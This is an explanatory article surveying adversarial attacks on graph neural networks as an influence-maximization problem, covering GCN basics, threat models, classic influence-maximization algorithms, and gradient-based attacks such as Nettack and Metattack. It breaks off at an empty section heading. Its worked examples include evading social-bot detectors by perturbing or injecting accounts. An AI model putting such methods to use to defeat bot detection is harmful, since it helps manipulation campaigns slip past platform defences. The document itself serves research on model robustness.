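# Influence Maximization as a Formulation of Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks

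## Graph neural networks and what an attacker may do to them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that predicts something about each node of a graph by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbors. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes the predictions wrong. Many published attacks let the attacker change the graph anywhere. In *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) considered a weaker attacker, who can alter only a few nodes and must choose which ones. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) treated this choice as influence maximization, the problem of picking a few people in a network so that something spreads from them to as many others as possible.

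### Labeling the nodes of a graph

*TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) presents a bot detection dataset of 1,000,000 Twitter users, of whom 139,943 are labelled "bot" and the rest "human". Each user is a node, and an edge joins two users if one follows the other. Each node also has features, which are numbers drawn from the account, such as its creation date or follower count. Bot detection is then an example of node classification, in which a model uses the graph, all the features and the labels of some accounts to predict the labels of the others.

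Bot operators tamper with their profiles and mix malicious posts with posts stolen from real people, so an account can look genuine when judged alone. A model can also use the account's connections, but its prediction for that account then depends on the features of other accounts, which an attacker can use to influence it.

The most common GNN is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the list of numbers that represents node $i$ after layer $l$, starting from the node's own features, $h_i^{(0)} = x_i$. One layer computes

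$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W_l \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \alpha_{ij}\, h_j^{(l-1)}\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains node $i$ and its neighbors. The layer takes a weighted average over them, multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W_l$ that all nodes share, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kipf and Welling's weights are $\alpha_{ij} = 1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where the degree $d_i$ is the number of nodes in $\mathcal{N}_i$. A common variant uses $\alpha_{ij} = 1/d_i$, which makes the sum a plain average. The theory behind the influence-based attacks uses the plain average, and so does the example below.

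Suppose three accounts form a path A–B–C, so A and C each share an edge with B but not with each other. Each account has a single feature. For simplicity, we set every learned weight to 1 and ignore ReLU. An attacker adds $\epsilon$ to A's feature. In the first layer, A's new value is the average of A and B, so it changes by $\epsilon/2$. B's is the average of all three accounts, so it changes by $\epsilon/3$. C's is the average of B and C, so it does not change. In the second layer, C's value is again the average of B and C, but B's value has already changed by $\epsilon/3$, so C's changes by $\epsilon/6$.

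| Altered account | Layers | A moves by | B moves by | C moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 5/12 | 5/18 | 1/6 |
| B | 2 | 5/12 | 4/9 | 5/12 |

All movements are multiples of $\epsilon$. A change therefore travels one edge per layer and gets weaker as it mixes with other accounts' features. The choice of node matters because, as the last row shows, with two layers altering B moves every account at least as far as altering A does. In a trained GCN, the learned matrices stretch or shrink the change, and ReLU can block it, since a value that stays negative gives zero both before and after the change.

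### From scores to mistakes

The last layer leaves out ReLU and produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class at each node. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. A node's margin over a rival class is the correct class's logit minus the rival's, so the prediction is correct if the margin over every rival is positive.

Suppose account C is a bot, and the model gives it a logit of 1.2 for "bot" and 1.0 for "human", so its margin is 0.2. Suppose also that each unit added to C's final value cuts the margin by 1. Only a sixth of any change to A's feature reaches C, so an attacker who alters A has to add more than 1.2 to that feature before the model classifies C as human. An attacker who alters B instead has to add more than 0.48.

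Training needs a loss, a smoother measure of error than right or wrong. Kipf and Welling turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to 1. They then use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single node is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. In 2020, Ma and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner loss to analyze attacks. For a single node, this is the highest logit minus the correct class's logit, which is zero if the prediction is right and positive otherwise.

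What an attacker usually cares about is the misclassification rate, the share of nodes that the model labels wrongly. With $H_{jk}$ for the logit of node $j$ and class $k$, and $y_j$ for the correct class, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_k H_{jk} \neq y_j\Big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Loss and misclassification rate can come apart badly. With two classes, pushing $p$ from 0.40 down to 0.04 on a node that the model already gets wrong adds about 2.3 to the cross-entropy and produces no new mistake. Pushing another node from 0.51 to 0.49 adds only 0.04, and the model makes one more error. An attack that chases the loss can spend its effort on the first kind of node.

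### The choices that define an attack

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) classified the attacks known at the time, and later papers have mostly kept its terms.

An attacker can change the features of existing nodes, add or delete edges, or inject new nodes and link them to real ones. *My Brother Helps Me* (Wang, 2023) describes an injection attack that places a new bot next to an existing one so that the detector flags neither. On two bot datasets the attack succeeded more than 73% of the time, and the detectors caught fewer than 13% of the new bots.

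Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the training data. Poisoning is harder to reason about because the model's parameters depend on the attack.

A targeted attack aims at particular nodes, while an untargeted attack aims to reduce overall accuracy. Jin and colleagues divide targeted attacks into direct attacks, which alter the target itself, and "influencer" attacks, which alter only other nodes and rely on the model to spread the effect to the target.

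The last choice is how much the attacker knows:

- A white-box attacker has everything, including parameters, training data and labels. This is the natural home of gradient-based attacks, which use derivatives of a loss to decide what to change.
- A gray-box attacker lacks the parameters but has, for instance, the training labels, and can use them to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the unseen victim.
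- A black-box attacker, in Jin and colleagues' sense, has neither parameters nor training labels. This attacker sees the graph and the features, and may query the model for its scores or labels.
- In the strict black-box setting, the attacker sees the graph but neither the model's parameters nor its predictions.

Papers use "black-box" inconsistently, so two attacks with that label may not be comparable. For Wang it means that the attacker knows nothing about the victim model, which is closer to the strict setting than to Jin and colleagues' definition. In *RoBCtrl*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also call their bot detectors black boxes, but they allow the operator some feedback, such as seeing which accounts the platform suspends, which amounts to a slow and risky kind of query. Ma and colleagues (2021) note the confusion and add that computer-vision researchers sometimes say "no-box"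 for a model that nobody can probe.

### An attacker with a few ordinary accounts

The usual budget in this literature, which Jin and colleagues also give, caps the total number of changed entries in the feature and edge tables but does not limit where the changes fall. An attacker could therefore make one small edit to each of a thousand accounts, or edit the most-followed account on the platform. Ma and colleagues objected in 2020 that real attackers can do neither. Someone who wants to disturb a social network typically controls a few bot accounts, which are unlikely to be among its most prominent members, and will struggle to hack a celebrity's account. The platform also does not publish its model.

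Their setting turns this into two limits on $S$, the set of nodes that the attacker alters:

$$|S| \le r \quad\text{and}\quad d_i \le m \ \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

The attacker may alter at most $r$ nodes, none with degree above $m$, because high degree is a rough proxy for celebrity. The attack is untargeted evasion in the strict black-box setting. In the experiments, $r$ is 1% of the nodes, and $m$ is the lowest degree among the best-connected 10% of nodes, or 30% in a harder version. On Cora, a small citation network, the attacker picks about 25 documents, from more than $10^{50}$ possible sets.

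Ma and colleagues divide the attack into two steps. In node selection, the attacker chooses the set $S$ of nodes to change. In feature perturbation, the attacker adds a vector $\epsilon$ to the features of each selected node, $x_i' = x_i + \epsilon$. The 2020 and 2021 papers both study the first step and hold the second fixed, with the same small $\epsilon$ for every selected node. The 2021 paper describes this as the attacker's worst case, since someone who knew more about individual accounts could tailor the change to each. *GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the two limits but argues that separating the steps makes the best attack harder to find.

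The perturbation vector is supposed to come from domain knowledge. For example, anyone can guess that age affects a model's income predictions, and in which direction. The features of the standard test graphs don't allow such guesses, so the experiments simulate the knowledge. In 2020 Ma and colleagues averaged the victim model's own gradients over all nodes, and kept only the 2% of features that mattered most and the direction in which to push each. In 2021 they took the same information from 20 separately trained GCNs instead. This is a clear improvement, but training those GCNs requires labels, which count as gray-box knowledge under Jin and colleagues' definitions. The node selection itself doesn't use any of this information.

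The setting assumes the attacker can see the whole graph, on the grounds that graph structure is usually exposed. Yang and colleagues dispute this in *RoBCtrl*, arguing that bot developers cannot see the full network. Whether the assumption holds presumably depends on the platform, since a public follower list is much easier to see than a private record of who messages whom. The untargeted goal also fits the bot example a little poorly, because an operator would normally want certain accounts to pass as human and would have no obvious use for errors everywhere else. The 2021 paper gives a more fitting example, in which an attacker changes the demographic details of a few hacked accounts so that a recommender system shows certain political content to many other users.

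### Victim models and test graphs

Besides the GCN, three models recur in this work.

- The graph attention network (GAT), from Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns how much weight to give each neighbor from the features of the two nodes, where a GCN fixes the weights by degree.
- The jumping knowledge network (JK-Net), from Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, passes the output of every layer to the end and combines them there, for example by taking the largest value of each entry, so that each node can draw on a nearer or wider neighborhood.
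- Simple Graph Convolution (SGC), from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, is a GCN without the nonlinearities between layers. What remains is repeated averaging followed by one learned matrix, and on many tasks it is about as accurate as a GCN. In this work it appears as a surrogate and not as a victim: Yang and colleagues use it in *GAIM* because a linear model makes the best perturbation easy to compute.

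In 2020 Ma and colleagues used a GCN with two layers and a JK-Net with seven, so altering a node could affect predictions up to two edges away in the GCN and up to seven in JK-Net.

Most of the test graphs are not social networks of the kind that motivated the setting. Three are citation networks, in which the model predicts a document's class from its words and citation links. Flickr is a graph of images, in which an edge joins two images that share some property, such as a location, gallery or commenter (*GraphSAINT*, 2019). Reddit comes from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), where the task is to predict which community a post belongs to. Two posts share an edge if the same user commented on both (*Deep Graph Infomax*, 2018).

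| Graph | A node is | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | a document | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Citeseer | a document | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Pubmed | a document | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |
| Flickr | an image | 89,250 | 899,756 | 500 | 7 |
| Reddit | a post | 232,965 | 11,606,919 | 602 | 41 |

The figures for the citation networks come from Kipf and Welling, and those for Flickr and Reddit come from *GAIM*. Papers sometimes use different versions of the same dataset. *GAIM* lists Cora with 2,485 nodes and 10,138 edges, and Pubmed with about twice as many edges as Kipf and Welling do, probably because it counts each edge in both directions. Accuracies "on Cora" from two papers may therefore refer to slightly different graphs.

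## Influence maximization from 2001 to 2014

An attacker who can alter only a few accounts is like a company that can give free samples to only a few people and hopes they will persuade others. *Mining the Network Value of Customers* (Domingos and Richardson, 2001) turned the company's problem into a calculation. Direct marketers at the time judged each customer only by the profit they expected from her own purchases. Domingos and Richardson added her network value, the expected profit from the people she influences, the people they influence, and so on. A customer who costs more to reach than she will ever spend may still be worth a free sample. Conversely, the company may waste a sample on someone whose friends would have persuaded her anyway.

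In Domingos and Richardson's 2001 model, a customer's probability of buying depends on which of her neighbors buy and on whether the company markets to her. The company wants to market to the set of customers that gives the highest expected profit, but it can't try every set. The most thorough of the shortcuts they proposed starts with nobody and repeatedly adds the customer who raises expected profit the most, until no addition helps. They did not prove how close its profit comes to the maximum.

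A year later, *Mining Knowledge-Sharing Sites for Viral Marketing* (Richardson and Domingos, 2002) made the model linear. A customer's probability of buying became a weighted average of her own inclination and her neighbors' probabilities. Effects then add up, so the company can score each customer separately. Everyone starts with a score of 1, and each round replaces a customer's score with the weighted sum of the scores of the people she influences. On Epinions, a product review site with over 75,000 users, the scores settled within 10 to 20 rounds. The 2020 attack on GNNs ranks nodes in almost the same way. But a linear model ignores redundancy, so it counts the fifth free sample in a close group of friends as much as the first.

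### Two models of spreading

In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) dropped the prices and profits and posed a discrete optimization problem. An active node stands for someone who has adopted the product, and once active it stays active. Given a network, a rule for how activity spreads and a number $k$, the problem is to choose $k$ starting nodes, or seeds, to maximize the expected number of active nodes at the end. They write $\sigma(A)$ for this expected number given a seed set $A$.

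Their first rule is the linear threshold model. Node $v$ gives each neighbor $w$ a weight $b_{v,w}$, and the weights that $v$ gives add up to at most 1. Each node also has a threshold $\theta_v$, which the model draws uniformly at random between 0 and 1 because nobody knows how easily a given person is persuaded. At each step, an inactive node becomes active if

$$\sum_{w \text{ active}} b_{v,w} \ge \theta_v.$$

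Suppose Carol gives a weight of 0.5 to Ann and 0.3 to Bob, and Dan gives 0.6 to Carol and 0.4 to Bob. Nobody influences Ann or Bob. Carol's threshold turns out to be 0.4 and Dan's 0.9. The company gives samples to Ann and Bob.

- In step 1, Carol's active neighbors have a total weight of 0.8, so she adopts the product. Dan's have only 0.4, which is Bob's weight, so he doesn't.
- In step 2, Carol is active too, which brings Dan's total to 1.0, and he adopts.

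If the company had given a sample to Ann alone, Carol would have adopted, but Dan would not have, because the influence on him would have reached only 0.6. If it had given one to Bob alone, neither Carol nor Dan would have adopted.

The second rule is the independent cascade model. When a node $v$ becomes active, it gets one chance to activate each inactive neighbor $w$, and succeeds with probability $p_{v,w}$. Each attempt is independent of the others, whereas in the threshold model the influence of several neighbors adds up.

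### Why the best seeds are hard to find

Kempe and colleagues proved that influence maximization is NP-hard in both models. This means that an algorithm that always found the best seeds quickly would also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows one. For the cascade model, their proof used one of these problems, set cover, which is the problem of deciding whether some $k$ sets in a given collection together contain all $n$ elements.

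The set cover question becomes a marketing problem on a graph with one node for each set, one node for each of the $n$ elements, and an edge from every set to each of its elements. Every edge transmits with probability 1. If $k$ sets cover all the elements, seeding those sets activates $n + k$ nodes. Otherwise, no $k$ seeds can activate that many, because seeding an element is never better than seeding a set that contains it. A fast way to find the best seeds would therefore also answer the set cover question quickly.

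Accepting a good set of seeds instead of the best one makes the problem easier, but only within a limit. In the journal version of the paper, Kempe and colleagues (2015) made many copies of each element in this network and showed that, for the cascade model, guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best spread is NP-hard. Computing $\sigma(A)$ exactly for one set of seeds is also intractable in general, so algorithms estimate it by simulating the spread many times.

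### Diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm

A simple algorithm reaches that 63%. The greedy algorithm starts with no seeds and, $k$ times over, adds the node that increases $\sigma$ the most. It is close to Domingos and Richardson's shortcut, but now it comes with a guarantee, because $\sigma$ has two properties. It is monotone, so adding a seed never reduces it. It is also submodular, which means that returns diminish: for any set $S$ inside a larger set $T$, and any node $v$ outside $T$,

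$$\sigma(S \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(S) \;\ge\; \sigma(T \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(T).$$

The guarantee itself is older and has nothing to do with networks. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I*, proved it for any non-negative function $f$ with these two properties. The argument is short. Let $S^*$ be the best set of $k$ elements, and $S_i$ the greedy set after $i$ picks. Now add the elements of $S^*$ to $S_i$ one at a time. The result is worth at least $f(S^*)$, because $f$ is monotone. Each element adds no more than it would have added to $S_i$ directly, because returns diminish, and that is no more than the next greedy pick adds. There are $k$ such elements, so

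$$f(S^*) - f(S_i) \;\le\; k\,\big[f(S_{i+1}) - f(S_i)\big].$$

Each pick therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the optimum. After $k$ picks, the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k f(S^*)$, which is less than $f(S^*)/e$, or about 37% of the optimum. With two seeds, greedy selection achieves at least 75% of the optimum, and this bound falls toward 63% as $k$ grows. If a company can afford $5k$ seeds, greedy selection achieves over 99% of what the best $k$ would.

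Because simulation only estimates $\sigma$, the guarantee for influence maximization is $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$, where more simulations make $\varepsilon$ smaller.

### Why random thresholds help

All of this depends on $\sigma$ being submodular, and in the threshold model, whether it is depends on whether the company knows people's thresholds. The table shows how many active people each person adds as the only seed and as a second seed after Bob. The "known" columns fix Carol's threshold at 0.4 and Dan's at 0.9, as above. The "random" columns average over all thresholds.

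| New seed | Known, alone | Known, after Bob | Random, alone | Random, after Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Carol | 1 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| Dan | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

With known thresholds, choosing Ann or Carol adds more once Bob has been chosen, because Bob's weight helps push Dan over his threshold of 0.9. Returns therefore increase, and the greedy proof fails. With random thresholds, nobody adds more after others have been chosen. For example, choosing Ann alone influences 1.8 people on average: Ann herself, Carol with probability 0.5, and Dan with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$.

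When the thresholds are known, the problem can be hard even to approximate. Kempe and colleagues showed this by taking the set cover network and attaching a huge number of extra nodes, each of which becomes active only when every element is active. Seeds that cover all the elements activate almost the whole network, and any other seeds activate almost none of it. An algorithm that guaranteed even a tiny fraction of the best spread would have to distinguish these cases, and so would solve set cover. The problem is easier when the company doesn't know the thresholds, because it then looks for seeds that do well on average, and averaging smooths out the jumps in spread.

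To prove that random thresholds give submodularity, Kempe and colleagues replaced the thresholds with a random choice of edges. For each node $v$, they selected at most one incoming edge, taking the edge from $w$ with probability $b_{v,w}$ and no edge with the remaining probability. The selected edges are "live", and a node becomes active if a path of live edges leads to it from a seed.

This process activates each set of nodes with the same probability as the threshold model. If Carol's active neighbors have a total weight of 0.5, a uniform threshold is at most 0.5 half the time, and her live edge comes from one of them half the time. The match also holds later on. Suppose neighbors with total weight $b_{\text{old}}$ have failed to activate a node, and then others with weight $b_{\text{new}}$ become active. In both processes the node now becomes active with probability

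$$\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1 - b_{\text{old}}}.$$

Diminishing returns follow from the live-edge description. Once every node has picked its edge, each seed reaches a definite set of nodes, and a new seed adds only those that the existing seeds don't already reach. Having more existing seeds can only shrink this addition. Since this is true for every pattern of live edges, it is also true of the average number of nodes reached, which is $\sigma$. The same proof works for the cascade model, where each edge is live independently with its own probability.

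Kempe and colleagues also considered a general threshold model, in which $v$ becomes active when $f_v(S) \ge \theta_v$, where $S$ is the set of $v$'s active neighbors. The function $f_v$ can be any monotone function with values from 0 to 1 that is zero for the empty set, and $\theta_v$ is still uniform. They conjectured that if every $f_v$ is submodular, then $\sigma$ is too. The live-edge argument doesn't cover every such case. The 2015 version of their paper gives an example in which a node has four neighbors. The first two to try to activate it each succeed with probability 1/2, and the rest always fail. No random choice of live edges reproduces those probabilities.

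Mossel and Roch (2009) proved the conjecture in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*. Their result means that if influence has diminishing returns at each node, the greedy guarantee holds for the whole network. The theorem also covers some non-uniform thresholds. If $F(x)$ is the probability that a threshold is at most $x$, then drawing thresholds from that distribution is equivalent to using uniform thresholds and setting $f_v(S) = F\big(\sum_{w \in S} b_{v,w}\big)$. This function is submodular whenever $F$ is concave, meaning its slope never increases. The 2021 attack on GNNs must also assume a distribution for its thresholds.

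### Greedy seeds on a real network

Kempe and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on a network of 10,748 physicists, with edges between co-authors, and chose up to 30 seeds. They could not compute the best possible spread, so they compared the algorithm with simpler rules for choosing seeds. In the linear threshold model, the greedy seeds activated about 18% more physicists than the seeds with the highest degree, and over 40% more than those with the shortest average distance to all other nodes. Many of the best-connected physicists were close to one another in the network, so targeting all of them was redundant.

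Redundancy was an even bigger problem in a cascade model where each co-authored paper gave a 10% chance of transmission. A well-chosen first seed activated almost 25% of the network, and further high-degree seeds added almost nothing. Beyond 12 seeds, randomly chosen seeds did better than those picked by either simple rule. These comparisons are convincing tests of how to choose seeds within a model, but they are weak evidence about real persuasion because the influence weights came from counts of joint papers or from a fixed probability.

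### Two ways to save time

The plain greedy algorithm is slow. Kempe and colleagues simulated the spread 10,000 times for each seed set they evaluated. At that rate, a straightforward search for 30 seeds among 10,748 people takes about 3 billion simulations.

Leskovec and colleagues reduced the number of evaluations in 2007 with a method called CELF, or lazy greedy evaluation. As Kempe and colleagues explain, it relies on the fact that a node's gain can only fall as the set of seeds grows, so an old gain is an upper limit on the current one. The algorithm works as follows:

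1. Compute every node's gain as the only seed, and sort the nodes by gain. The top node becomes the first seed.
2. Recompute the gain of the node that is now at the top of the list.
3. If the new gain is at least as high as the next node's old gain, make this node a seed. Otherwise, move it down to its new place in the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $k$ seeds.

With random thresholds, Bob is the first seed in the example, with a gain of 1.88. Ann's recomputed gain of 1.80 beats Carol's old gain of 1.60, so Ann becomes the second seed and the algorithm never recomputes Carol's or Dan's gain. Lazy evaluation keeps the greedy guarantee and usually saves a lot of work, but in the worst case it has to recompute every node's gain in every round.

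Borgs, Brautbar and colleagues (2012), in *Maximizing Social Influence in Nearly Optimal Time*, changed what the simulations measure. Their method, now known as reverse influence sampling, picks a random node and finds out who could have reached it:

1. Pick a node uniformly at random.
2. Search backward from it, following each incoming edge with that edge's transmission probability. Record the set of all nodes found, including the starting node.
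3. Repeat until the searches have examined a preset total number of edges.
4. Choose the node that appears in the most recorded sets, then delete those sets. Do this $k$ times.

In a network of $n$ nodes, the chance that a random recorded set contains at least one seed from $A$ is exactly $\sigma(A)/n$. Good seeds are therefore nodes that together appear in as many sets as possible. Choosing them is a coverage problem with a monotone and submodular objective, so the greedy choice in step 4 has the usual guarantee, apart from a small sampling error. The same sets are used for all $k$ choices, so the algorithm doesn't have to simulate again after choosing a seed.

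The limit in step 3 applies to the total work because the number of sets needed varies by network. Searches find large sets only if some nodes have a lot of influence, and a large influence takes fewer samples to estimate.

With $m$ edges, the running time is $O((m+n)\,k\,\varepsilon^{-2}\log n)$, whereas earlier algorithms with a comparable guarantee needed time at least proportional to $mnk$. An earlier bound omitted the factor $k$, and *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (2026) cites a revised version of the paper for the correction. Newer algorithms avoid that factor, and *Maximizing Social Influence in Almost Linear Time* (2026) gives one that runs in time near-linear in $n + m$.

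*Influence Maximization* (Tang, Xiao and Shi, 2014) made reverse sampling practical with an algorithm called TIM. Its first phase finds a lower bound on the best possible spread. According to *A Survey on Influence Maximization in a Social Network* (2018), TIM uses this bound to set a sampling parameter. The second phase draws the sets and solves the coverage problem. TIM works for any model that live edges can describe, including the linear threshold model. In that model, each node has at most one live incoming edge, so the backward search is a single random walk. In the example, the probability that a walk includes Bob is 1 if it starts at Bob, 0.3 if it starts at Carol, 0.58 if it starts at Dan, and 0 if it starts at Ann. The average is 0.47, and multiplying by four people gives Bob's expected spread, 1.88.

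*Scalable Adversarial Attack Algorithms on Influence Maximization* (Sun, Rui and Chen, 2022) studies attacks on influence maximization, not the use of influence maximization to attack GNNs.

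## Gradient-based attacks on graph models from 2018

Influence maximization needs only a network and a rule for how things spread. A gradient-based attack needs a model and a loss. Training uses the derivatives of the loss to find out how to change the model's parameters so that the loss falls. An attacker can use derivatives of the same loss to find out how to change the input so that the loss rises. If the attacker changes one input $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes by about

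$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}\,\delta.$$

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute derivatives in a neural network, computes them for all inputs at once, so the attacker can rank every possible change without trying any of them. In the earlier example of three accounts on a path, the derivative of C's margin is −1/6 with respect to A's feature and −5/12 with respect to B's, which is why a smaller change to B's feature was enough.

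### Why edges are harder than features

A feature can often change by a small amount, but an edge is either present or absent, so the entry $A_{uv}$ of the adjacency matrix $A$ is 1 if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to $A_{uv}$ measures the effect of a slight change in the edge's weight, but the attacker has to add or delete the whole edge.

The difference can lead to the wrong choice. For example, if the accounts on the same path A–B–C have values 6, 1 and 5, and a single layer computes plain averages, C's output is the average of 1 and 5, which is 3. The attacker wants to raise this output.

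| Change | Estimate from the derivative | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Add edge A–C | +1.5 | +1 |
| Delete edge B–C | +1 | +2 |

The derivative is larger for adding an edge, but deleting one has twice the effect. In an average, each neighbor matters less as the number of neighbors grows, so the derivative overstates the effect of an addition and understates that of a deletion. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) plotted the derivative against the actual change in loss for edges in their graphs. The two often differed, sometimes even in sign.

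The attacker also has many possible changes to choose from. Cora has 2,708 documents and so about 3.7 million pairs, each of which the attacker could connect or disconnect. Most attacks deal with this in one of two ways. A greedy attack flips the edge with the best score, recomputes the scores and repeats. A relaxed attack allows fractional edges during the search and turns them back into whole edges at the end.

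GradArgmax, a greedy attack from 2018, deletes the edges with the largest derivatives. Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* that it can't add edges. To save memory, it stores only existing edges, so it has no derivatives for pairs of nodes with no edge between them.

### Nettack: exact scores on a simpler model

Zügner and colleagues' own attack, Nettack, avoids the problem with derivatives by computing the effect of each edge flip exactly. This would be too slow on a full GCN, so they use a surrogate model, a two-layer GCN without ReLU. Its logits are $\hat{A}^2 X W$, where $\hat{A}$ holds the averaging weights, $X$ the features and $W$ a single learned matrix. For a target node $v$ whose class is $c_0$, the attacker wants to maximize

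$$\max_{c \ne c_0}\,[\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc_0},$$

which is the target's margin with the sign reversed. The attack works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the labeled nodes.
2. For each edge the attacker may flip, compute the surrogate's loss after the flip. Score each feature change by its derivative, which is exact here because the logits are linear in the features.
3. Make the change with the highest score, and repeat until the budget runs out.

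Step 2 is fast because one flip affects few entries of $\hat{A}^2$, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time. To avoid changes that someone might notice, they also require the degree distribution to stay almost the same and allow a document to gain only words that plausibly occur alongside the ones it already has.

Li and colleagues class Nettack as a non-gradient attack because its edge scores don't use derivatives, but later papers on gradient-based attacks used its surrogate model and compared their attacks with it. Nettack is a gray-box attack because the attacker needs the graph, the features and the training labels but not the victim model's parameters.

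Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 nodes. The attacker could make two more changes than the target had neighbors, and the victim GCN then trained on the altered graph. The attack reduced the share of targets the GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. A plain gradient attack did almost as well on Cora-ML, leaving 3% correct, but on a network of political blogs it left 41% correct, compared with 6% for Nettack.

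These figures are for direct attacks. In the influencer version, the attacker could alter only five of the target's neighbors, which is closer to what someone who controls a few accounts could do. On Cora-ML, the model still classified 67% of the targets correctly under this attack. Attacking a node through its neighbors is much harder, even for an attacker who knows the labels and tailors each change to one target.

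### Metattack: gradients through training

Nettack aims at one node at a time and treats the surrogate's parameters as fixed. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, wanted to lower a model's accuracy on the whole graph by poisoning its training data. Their attack, usually known as Metattack, solves a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A')\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(A')\big).$$

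The attacker chooses the altered graph $A'$, the model $f$ trains on it and ends up with parameters $\theta^*$, and the attacker wants the loss after training to be high. An edge therefore matters in two ways, through the predictions and through the parameters. After $T$ steps of training, the derivative is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} = \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA}.$$

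Zügner and Günnemann compute the second term by differentiating through the whole training run, which has 100 steps in their experiments. They call the result a meta-gradient because researchers had used the same technique to tune the settings of a learning algorithm, and they treat the graph as such a setting.

Each pair of nodes gets the score

$$S(u,v) = \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA_{uv}}\,(1 - 2A_{uv}).$$

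The last factor is 1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a high score means that flipping the pair should raise the loss. The attack flips the highest-scoring pair, retrains the surrogate from scratch and repeats. It is another gray-box attack. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or the labels of the test nodes. In the strongest version, the surrogate predicts these labels before the attack starts, and the attack treats the predictions as correct.

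The full attack changed 5% of the edges and raised a GCN's misclassification rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%. A simplified attack that drops the second term of the derivative raised it to only 17.2%, less than the 18.0% reached by a baseline that deletes random edges within classes and adds random edges between classes. So almost all of the full attack's effect came from how the changed edges affect training.

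In another experiment that supports this, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges. The accuracy of a GCN trained on the clean graph fell only from 85% to 83% when tested on the altered one. A GCN trained on the altered graph did badly even when tested on the clean one. An edge that ruins training can thus be nearly harmless at test time, which is one reason not to compare poisoning results directly with evasion results.

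Metattack needs a derivative for every pair of nodes at every training step, and Zügner and Günnemann put its limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. On Pubmed, which is about that size, they ran a less demanding approximation.

### Fractional edges and projection

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, replaced greedy flips with a relaxed search. They give every pair of nodes a number $s_i$ between 0 and 1, which acts as the probability of flipping that pair. The search is then continuous, and the attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for such problems. Written for a loss that the attacker wants to raise, each round computes

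$$s \leftarrow \Pi\big[\,s + \eta\,\nabla_s \mathcal{L}\,\big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces the result with the closest point that respects the budget. Xu and colleagues proved that when the total exceeds the budget, the projection subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from every entry and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with $\mu$ chosen so that the clipped entries add up to the budget. For example, if the budget is one edge and three pairs have reached 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, subtracting 0.2 from each and clipping gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1.

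After 200 rounds, the attacker generates 20 graphs by flipping each pair with its final probability, then keeps the most harmful one within the budget.

This is a white-box evasion attack. Changing 5% of the edges raised the misclassification rate of a GCN on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy attack on the same fixed model. The relaxed search seems to improve on choosing one edge at a time, at least at this budget. Metattack reached only 22.7%, but the comparison is unfair because Metattack changes edges to disrupt training, and this GCN had already been trained. Xu and colleagues also let the model retrain during the attack. In that setting, a variant of their method with the Carlini-Wagner loss performed about as well as Metattack, with misclassification rates of 30.5% against 29.6% on Cora and 39.6% against 39.7% on Citeseer.

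### Attacks on graphs with millions of nodes
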